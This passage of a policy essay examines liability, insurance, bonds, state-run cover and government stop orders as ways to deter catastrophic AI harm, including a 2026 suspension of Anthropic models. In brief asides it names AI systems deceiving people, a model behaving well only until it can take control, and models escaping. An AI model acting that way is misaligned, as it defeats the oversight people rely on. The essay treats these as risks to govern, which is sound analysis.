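A state's courts or legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they can't override the limits on punitive damages that the US Supreme Court has derived from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court struck down $2 million in punitive damages for $4,000 of harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would be acceptable.

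In Weil's clinical trial, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to one. A cap of nine to one would limit each participant to $900,000 in punitive damages, for a total of $90 million, or 4.5 percent of the $2 billion expected loss. A cap based on the injury also gives the developer a reason to dispute how badly the plaintiffs were hurt. Law Journal Newsletters' *An Economist Defends Against Punitive Damages* (2008) recommends that defendants do this.

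The Supreme Court has sometimes let juries count harm that didn't occur. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. This helps Weil, but *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people who aren't part of the case, and limited potential harm to what the plaintiff could have suffered. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the case. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one plaintiff amounts to only about $1,000 in expected harm.

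Weil argues that a statute could remove much of the constitutional difficulty by giving developers fair notice. Notice would help, but it doesn't answer the objection about people outside the case. A legislature might do better to make most of the award a civil penalty that the state collects for everyone the developer endangered. Weil has suggested that plaintiffs need not receive all the punitive damages. A separate constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply, but the state would at least be claiming for a risk to the public.

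### Can a jury price a one-in-10,000 risk?

Weil suggests that expert witnesses could estimate the risk using two sets of tests of the model. The first would estimate the probability that the model was capable of causing a particular kind of catastrophe, and the second the probability that it would do so if it could. If experts put each probability at 1 percent, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from every route to catastrophe that the experts identify gives a minimum for *N*, because they will have missed some.

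The jury has to estimate the risk as it looked when the developer deployed the system. That will be difficult for jurors who have just spent weeks hearing how the system deceived people. Weil says the failure itself shouldn't raise the estimate, although the way the system failed may show what the developer should have known.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because deterrence depends on the average payment a developer expects. This reply is weaker when developers have limited assets, because inconsistent juries then deter less even if their average estimate is correct. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 10,000. One jury in ten puts it at 1 in 1,000 and the other nine put it at zero, so their average estimate is correct. If the chance of a near miss is 10 percent, the one jury awards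 $10 billion and the others award nothing, an average of $1 billion. But a developer worth $5 billion can pay only half of the large award, so its average payment is $500 million.

A fixed formula would be more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that would increase punitive damages with the number of items an incident met on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers that formula arbitrary, partly because many of the items aren't simple yes-or-no questions, but would accept a better one set by statute.

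Weil also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information. However, regulators can often manage with a rougher estimate. A $2 million security review that halves the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worthwhile whether that chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The same difference would change a jury's award by a factor of ten.

### The burden on useful products

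Strict liability could stop a developer from releasing a product whose benefits outweigh its risks, because the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical model would bring society $300 million in benefits, including $80 million for the developer, and cause $100 million in expected harm. Society would gain a net $200 million from the release, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose $20 million and would therefore cancel it.

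Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a court that asks whether the developer behaved reasonably can consider the benefits to other people. Weil would instead keep the charge and subsidise the benefit. In the example, a $30 million grant would make the release profitable and still leave the developer with a reason to reduce the risk. This is the better solution if the government can identify which products deserve a subsidy. The objection also weakens as the danger grows. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and the developer should cancel the release.

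A heavy charge in one country could also push AI development to other countries. Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that courts may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few local assets, and that liability has little influence on governments that build or use AI themselves.

### Would developers buy safety or lawyers?

Trout doubts that developers would respond to such large and unpredictable awards by making their systems safer, since a strong legal team might look like a better investment. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a similar response in cybersecurity, where companies facing lawsuits over stolen data bought insurance. Insurers couldn't easily tell which companies were well protected, so they based most premiums on revenue and industry. A company that improved its security often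 paid the same premium as before.

Liability also made it harder to learn from failures. After a breach, insurers brought in lawyers to oversee the investigation, and the lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might obtain the record. The damages Weil proposes would depend on that kind of evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that only regulation in advance is likely to change AI companies' behaviour much.

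The comparison with AI isn't exact. Cyber insurers sell policies to thousands of ordinary businesses and can't examine each one closely, while there are only a few frontier developers. A developer facing a possible $1 billion award would also have more reason to improve its safeguards than a shop that might lose customer records, but it would have just as much reason to control what its investigators write down.

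### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, no American court or legislature appears to have adopted Weil's proposal for punitive damages. Weil expects courts to resist such a large change, and notes that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. Strict liability is a smaller step. But in August the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law if judges regard AI as socially useful.

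Proposed bills on liability for AI disasters would change it in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It provides no punitive damages for near misses, and the harm in Weil's clinical trial would fall far below its thresholds. An Illinois bill with similar thresholds would instead protect developers from lawsuits over such disasters if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). That would weaken deterrence for some of the largest disasters that a developer could still pay for.

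In August, OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms. These cases could show whether courts treat a chatbot as a product, what counts as reasonable care, and whether ignoring internal warnings is reckless enough for ordinary punitive damages. They are unlikely to test Weil's main idea, because a jury can assess the harm to one user without putting a price on a catastrophe.

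The Hugging Face breach comes closer. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, and those documents could show what the company knew about the risk. Under current law, a company in Hugging Face's position might have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Ramakrishnan would let such a company take its case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves much like a human criminal. This would change the law less than strict liability would, and it would make ordinary damages easier to recover.

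Weil's punitive damages would still face the constitutional limit, even for a much smaller risk than in the earlier example. Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $5 million, and the test had a 10 percent chance of causing such a breach and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster would be $10 million and the award would be $100 million, or 20 times Hugging Face's loss.

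## Can insurance, bonds and shared funds make a developer pay before a disaster?

Under Weil's punitive damages, a developer would pay only after a near miss that injures someone, whereas compulsory insurance would make it pay every year, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $20 billion of liability cover, and each year the developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that uses up all of it. The insurer expects to pay out $200 million a year, so it has to charge that much plus a loading for its expenses, profit and uncertainty. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer can tell, the premium before loading falls by $100 million a year.

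Insurance also provides some of the repeated dealings that are missing when a disaster happens only once. At each renewal, the insurer can inspect the developer, raise the premium, demand a new safeguard or withdraw cover. If a developer can't legally operate without cover, withdrawing it effectively excludes the developer, and the insurer can do this before any harm occurs.

Insurers can profit from reducing the risks they cover. The Institute for Law & AI explains that lower risk lets an insurer offer lower premiums and win customers, and that once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Car insurers, for example, pay for safety training and for devices that record how people drive.

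### When cover dulls caution

An insured company has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Whether compulsory insurance makes a developer more careful depends on how the insurer sets the price and how much the developer could have lost without insurance. The table shows what a developer would gain each year by halving the risk in the example above.

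| | Developer worth $5 billion | Developer worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | $25 million | $100 million |
| **Full cover at a fixed premium** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Fixed premium, but the developer pays the first $2 billion** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Full cover at a premium that follows the risk** | $100 million | $100 million |

A fixed premium gives developers less incentive to invest in safety than no insurance does. A premium that follows the risk makes the small developer willing to pay four times as much for safety, because it no longer ignores the harm it couldn't have paid for. For the rich developer, this premium only restores the incentive it had under liability alone.

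In Trout's general framework, insurance reduces harm on balance if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. That can happen only if something was already distorting the company's decisions and the insurer has the means and motive to correct it. The insurer can inspect the company, set conditions, leave it with part of the loss and refuse to pay after gross negligence.

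Inability to pay is only one of the things that distort a developer's incentives. Safety research is expensive and much of its benefit goes to rivals, so each company does too little. An accident at one company would also damage the reputation of the others. Executives may ignore the risk of a rare disaster, but they can't overlook an insurance premium they pay every year. An insurer that covers the whole industry can also pay for research that no single company would fund. American car insurers did something similar when they financed an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

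Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on a company to prevent such harm. Insurance does little about deliberate attacks, because nobody can buy cover for harm they intend to cause.

### What insurers cover in late 2026

Developers can't buy anything like $20 billion of AI cover today. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had as much as $300 million, though others disputed the figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance hadn't paid all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

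Insurers have also been removing AI from ordinary business policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability cover, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes a very broad clause proposed by the insurer WR Berkley, which would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG asked for similar permission but said it had no immediate plans to use it. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes.

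Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. That silence may help policyholders, because courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in their favour, but it also invites disputes. Drawing on Trout and on the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the likely position is roughly this:

| Harm | Would an existing policy pay? |
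|---|---|
| **An AI agent's bad advice loses a customer money** | A technology errors policy might, unless it excludes AI |
| **A machine run by AI injures someone** | Product or general liability cover might |
| **An AI system discriminates against job applicants** | Product liability cover would not, because the harm isn't physical |
| **An agent makes a data breach worse** | A few cyber policies might |
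| **An AI-assisted attack brings down a power grid** | Almost certainly not |

Insurers lack data on AI losses, and they fear that many claims will arrive together. Insurance normally works because most policyholders don't have an accident in the same year. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that the industry could absorb one company's AI failure, but not a flaw in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once.

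Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help build an AI insurance market so that businesses will adopt AI faster. That aim partly conflicts with using insurance as a sanction, because cheap cover would speed up adoption, but a developer with a dangerous model should find cover expensive or unavailable.

### Trout's narrow mandate

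A government could order every company that builds or uses AI to carry, say, $100 million of insurance. Trout expects this to achieve little. Insurers would spread their attention across thousands of policyholders, exclude catastrophes wherever they legally could, and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the business they cover and so have no reason to challenge its view of the danger.

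Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each policy would provide at least about $2 billion and could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating, and a developer could not use a captive, meaning an insurer it owns.

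Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If the chance of a full claim were 1 percent a year, expected claims would be $20 million a year, and most of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty.

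The developers could avoid much of that loading by forming a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, and the developers could lend it engineers who understand the models. If they couldn't agree on one, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool and offer cover at a higher price. Either way, one institution would have the job of studying these risks.

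The sums are small for the biggest companies. Anthropic could pay $200 million a year from its existing cash and short-term investments for centuries. If the mutual priced a 1 percent risk accurately, halving that risk would save a member only $10 million a year. The mutual would so have to influence rich developers mainly through its conditions, for example by refusing to cover a model until outsiders had tested its safeguards. A developer could ignore that refusal unless the government treated operating without cover as a serious offence.

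Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from compulsory AI insurance. The company did not fund the research.

### Can insurers price a disaster that has never happened?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe frontier developer from a dangerous one, since cyber insurers largely failed to do this with ordinary businesses. Trout accepts that pricing would be crude but argues that it would still help. A premium based on how many customers a developer serves would discourage it from expanding a dangerous product too fast, even though it wouldn't reward better safeguards. Insurers can also require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk. Cyber insurers, for example, often require staff to log in with more than one proof of identity.

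Insurers have a mixed record with catastrophes, though they have done well with dangers they recognised. Two cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums, partly because their policies limited what they owed. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, insurers typically included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge.

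Trout's best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 study of past accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The longer American record is less clear. Over 4,000 reactor-years, the insurers' rate would imply ten such accidents and the report's rate 0.2. The country's large commercial reactors have had one, at Three Mile Island in 1979, although operators became more careful after it. The insurers overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

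The developers that own a mutual could also vote for weak standards and low premiums if they all wanted to release models quickly. Trout relies on the rating requirement to prevent premiums from being too low. That protects the mutual's ability to pay claims, but the mutual could still tolerate dangerous conduct whose worst effects exceeded its policy limits. Trout also notes that a single insurer might oppose one member's attempt to raise safety standards, because courts could then hold the other members to the same standards. Independent directors and a public inspector with access to the mutual's files would reduce both problems.

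Insurers might also lobby against stricter liability, since they would have to pay the claims. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence.

The remaining worry is that a government will rely on the insurer and never build its own expertise. Trout answers that private rules often lead to public ones, as when car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags, and that companies police themselves better when they fear government intervention. Both replies assume that the government can still intervene. Insurance should therefore supplement an AI regulator rather than replace it, especially for harms far above the policy limits.

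### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry private insurance, placed liability for accidents on them and promised government money for losses above the limit of that insurance. Insurers formed a joint pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the insurance. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a charge on the industry.

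Today the money comes in layers:

- Private insurance pays the first $500 million for an accident at a site.
- If the harm is greater, the operator of every reactor in the country pays a share, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.
- The two layers add up to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, and Congress decides what further help to give the victims.

The private layer resembles the insurance that Trout wants for AI. The pool inspects each site and adds a surcharge to the premium if it finds weaknesses. These surcharges correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings and with the industry's own safety index, which suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from riskier ones even with very few accidents to learn from. But after inflation, the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957.

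The shared layer gives operators a reason to watch one another. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. After Three Mile Island, operators founded an institute whose inspectors visit every plant. They were also worried about the industry's reputation, so the shared charge doesn't fully explain that decision. No American accident has yet triggered the charge.

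When developers share a loss equally, the one that caused it pays no more than the others. Suppose five AI developers agree to split the cost of any $20 billion disaster, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of causing one. Each would owe $4 billion per disaster. Halving its own risk would save a developer $20 million a year on average, while persuading the other four to halve theirs would save it $80 million. Each would therefore have good reason to inspect its rivals but too little reason to improve its own safeguards. If the developer at fault instead paid the first $10 billion and the other four split the rest, each would save an average of $50 million a year by halving its own risk and another $50 million by getting its rivals to halve theirs.

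AI developers would probably be worse at watching one another than electricity companies, most of which had local monopolies and didn't compete for customers. A developer could use an inspection to learn a rival's secrets or delay the rival's next model. So the fund would need its own inspectors, who could tell the other members that a safeguard had failed without revealing how the model works.

### Is a liability cap a subsidy?

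Critics say the cap on nuclear liability gives operators free protection. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm, the industry would pay about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the protection would be worth $840,000 per reactor a year. Defenders reply that companies would not have built the plants without a cap, and that an operator facing $100 billion in claims would go bankrupt anyway.

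The bankruptcy argument is weaker for the largest AI developers, whose owners have far more to lose. With a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion disaster, a $20 billion cap would cut the expected loss of Anthropic's owners from $10 billion to $200 million. Trout thinks a high cap would do limited harm because companies probably stop adding precautions once the potential damage passes some level. That may be true of an industry that has already bought the obvious safeguards, but it is risky to assume it of AI, where the best safeguards may still be unaffordable or undeveloped. Governments should not offer AI developers a cap merely to make insurance cheaper.

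Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the state supports compensation schemes for vaccines and nuclear power partly because the public benefits from both, and that public spending is harder to justify for a private technology without a clear public benefit.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best field evidence comes from oil and gas. When a well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak into groundwater. A small company can instead take the profits, go bankrupt and leave an orphan well for the state to plug. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to provide financial security, usually through a surety bond, in which a company called a surety promises to pay if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico’s Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators* explains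 that a surety, unlike an insurer, can then demand the money back from the operator. A bond therefore creates less moral hazard than insurance.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used records of thousands of Texas firms to study the effects of a rule requiring bonds. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule reached them. Boomhower could therefore compare, in the same month, firms that already had bonds with firms that didn't yet need them. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year, counted from March to February.

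| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest fifth** | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| **Second fifth** | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| **Middle fifth** | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| **Fourth fifth** | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| **Largest fifth** | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Among the firms that stayed, the smaller 80 percent cut their output by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

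Pollution fell too. After the change, departing firms left about three orphan wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter, almost entirely among small firms. The number of blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

The blowout result is less certain than the others. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms, so he used statewide totals. The comparison also starts in June 2001, when the law passed, months before any firm needed a bond. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51 percent, but the margin of error runs from about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent. The Louisiana comparison supports the findings on departures and orphan wells more firmly.

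The bonds were small compared with the cost of cleanup. According to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, an operator with up to ten wells needed a bond of only $25,000, or $2,500 a well for an operator with ten. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that Texas expected to spend $303 million cleaning up 6,000 wells, or about $50,000 each.

Such small bonds could still change behaviour because the firms were also small. Each firm in the smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of cover also depended on a firm's finances and safety record, so the firms most likely to leave damage behind found cover hardest to get. The worst polluters left the industry.

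A $25,000 bond would be too small to influence a frontier developer. To have a similar effect, a bond would have to be large compared with the developer's revenue, and the surety would need to know which developers were careless. Such a bond would also exclude some careful start-ups that could not afford the fee or the collateral. That may be acceptable if it keeps reckless start-ups away from dangerous models, but even fewer companies would then control the technology.

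Texas also shows how a bonding scheme can weaken. By April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37 percent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water*. In 2015, bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. The federal government has raised its minimum statewide bond from $25,000 to $500,000, but operators have until June 2027 to comply, according to BLM's *Oil and Gas Bonding*.

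Companies can also pass the liability to someone poorer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to go to smaller firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI company might similarly put its riskiest project into a subsidiary with few assets. To prevent this, a legislature could make the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's bond, and could require new security before anyone transfers a dangerous model.

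### Deposits that a developer has to earn back

Operators get their bonds back once they meet their obligations. In Wyoming, regulators must try to contact the landowner before releasing certain bonds, according to the National Association of Division Order Analysts. Under a similar bonding rule for AI, a developer would pay a deposit before training a dangerous model and get it back by proving that it had acted safely.

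The main advantage is that the developer has to prove it complied. Suppose the company that could save $2 million by skipping a security review had posted a $1 billion deposit that it could recover only by producing the completed review. If it skipped the review, it would lose the deposit unless it could forge the evidence. The chance of a penalty would rise from the 20 percent in the earlier example to nearly 100 percent without more inspectors. The money would also be available if the company went bankrupt.

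A deposit also costs an honest developer money. If the company could earn 10 percent elsewhere and the deposit paid 4 percent, tying up $1 billion would cost it $60 million a year. A surety bond would probably be cheaper for a developer with a good record.

Proof of safety is harder to define for an AI model than for an oil well. An inspector can see that a well is plugged, but a year without a disaster is weak evidence that a model is safe, because it might behave well only until it has an opportunity to take control. The refund should therefore depend on things an inspector can check, such as completed tests, secure weights and honest incident reports. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the danger has no end date, so the regulator would have to decide whether the model was safe to publish before returning the money.

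### The state as insurer of last resort

No private insurer could cover a disaster costing trillions of dollars. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government provide the cover and charge developers for the risk. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. If a run carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million.

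For human extinction, the fee is effectively a tax, since nobody would be left to compensate. It could still discourage dangerous projects because the developer pays it beforehand. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, it doesn't require a near miss, an injured plaintiff or a jury.

The difficulty is estimating the risk. A government agency would estimate how much each kind of disaster would cost, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey. To encourage honest answers, Trout proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

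Suppose the survey asks whether a certain model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The experts predict on average that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. A yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and a no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do. Each expert can therefore expect their real opinion to be more common than the group predicts, so honesty is the best strategy if most others are honest too.

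Developers would want to report low risks to reduce their fees. To counter this, Trout would choose mostly independent respondents and ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout would also fine collusion and reward people who expose it. A developer could still exaggerate a rival's risk, which is another reason to keep developers a small minority of respondents.

The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest experts can all be wrong. Nobody can check their estimates against a record of disasters, and if they all overlook the same risk, the fee won't reflect it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

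Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators paid for government protection because running a plant more safely didn't reduce them. The fees depended only on the plant's maximum power. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault. Two developers training equally large models would pay the same, even if one had left its weights almost unprotected. The survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards as well as the size of its model.

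Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The formula rewards research that helps the whole industry, though developers could abuse it by secretly funding one another's projects.

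A developer that can afford the fee can still go ahead. A company that expects its next model to earn $50 billion would pay $100 million without much hesitation. If the experts had put the risk at 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 100, that fee would be a hundredth of what it should have been.

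## When should a developer be stopped before any harm is done?

Under exclusion, an authority refuses a developer permission in advance or orders it to stop, whereas a fee lets the developer pay and go ahead. If the harm would be irreversible, the authority has to act before it occurs. Curl and Rozenshtein add that speed matters too, since an attack on critical infrastructure may leave no time to respond.

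### Seven ways to stop a developer

| Form of exclusion | What it prevents | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence to train** | The creation of a dangerous model | Once the model exists |
| **Approval before release** | Public use of the model | If the model escapes or someone steals it during testing |
| **Court injunction** | A particular act that someone can describe to a judge | Once the developer has acted |
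| **Suspension of training or deployment** | Further training, or further use of a model the developer hosts | Once someone else has a copy, or users have what they need from it |
| **Withdrawal from a market** | New use in one country or region | If the harm starts elsewhere or inside the company |
| **Loss of chips or cloud computing** | Large new training runs | Once the model exists and someone needs to run only a few copies |
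| **Ordered deletion** | Further use of the developer's own copies | Once a copy has left the developer |

An authority that acts early has less evidence. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a training licence has to depend on the developer's plans, the developer's security and the size of the training run. An authority that waits until release can test the model, but by then it may already have escaped, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

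Cutting off chips is the bluntest method, because the same chips can train a weather model or a chatbot. It also encourages workarounds. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Chinese firms that responded to American chip controls by developing models that needed less computing power.

An injunction is more precise. When deciding whether to grant one before a full trial, an American federal court usually considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether irreparable harm is likely without the order, which side would suffer more and what the public interest requires. Irreversibility therefore already counts in the plaintiff's favour. But somebody outside the company has to know what it is planning and have a right to sue.

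Deletion has the clearest precedents. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement requiring the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with customers' pictures. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. In December 2023 it went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

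These cases show that a regulator can make a company give up a model as well as money. But they concerned misuse of people's data, not the danger of a catastrophe. A frontier developer that kept its training data and code could build the model again, so a deletion order would need to cover the data and code too, or come with a ban on retraining.

A developer must also be able to carry out any order to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

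### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government stopped two of Anthropic's frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Mythos 5 is very good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic first offered it only to selected users. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and Anthropic released it to the public.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for up to 30 days of government testing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that a senior White House official had suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The order rejected that idea. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

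Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models because it feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company turned the models off for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

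The stop worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models and could switch them off and on again. If it had published their weights, the directive would have come too late.

It is harder to judge whether the stop was justified. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The stop also harmed security. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that hospitals, banks and utilities can use the same ability to find and repair their own flaws. Letting selected organisations back in early reduced that harm.

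Excluding one developer was enough to make a rival seek approval before a public launch, although no law required it to. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, because the government had asked it to. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer. The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

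### Two kinds of mistake

An authority can stop a safe model or let a dangerous one go ahead. Let *p* be the probability that the model would cause a disaster, *H* the harm from the disaster, and *C* the cost to society of stopping a model that was safe. Stopping is the better choice when the expected cost of a wrongful go exceeds that of a wrongful stop:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

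The American judge Richard Posner proposed much the same formula for preliminary injunctions in 1986. It compares the plaintiff's harm, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff is right, with the defendant's harm, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff is wrong.

Suppose stopping a safe model for 30 days costs society $1 billion and banning it permanently costs $100 billion. The table shows how likely a disaster has to be for each measure to be worthwhile.

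| | Disaster costs $10 billion | Disaster costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| **30-day stop** | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| **Permanent ban** | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The formula holds only if stopping the model prevents all the harm. If a 30-day stop has an even chance of preventing a trillion-dollar disaster, the threshold doubles to 0.2 percent. If copies are already in circulation and the stop would prevent nothing, no probability of disaster can justify it.

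A regulator will usually have to rely on imperfect tests. Suppose one model in 2,000 would cause the trillion-dollar disaster. That probability, 0.05 percent, is below every threshold in the table, so the regulator allows a model unless there is specific evidence against it. Suppose also that the regulator's test correctly identifies 95 percent of safe models and 95 percent of dangerous ones.

A model that fails the test has about a 0.9 percent chance of being dangerous. That justifies a 30-day stop but not a ban. The regulator uses the 30 days to run a second, independent test. If the model fails again, the chance rises to 15 percent and a ban is worthwhile. If the model passes, the chance falls back to 0.05 percent and the regulator should lift the stop.

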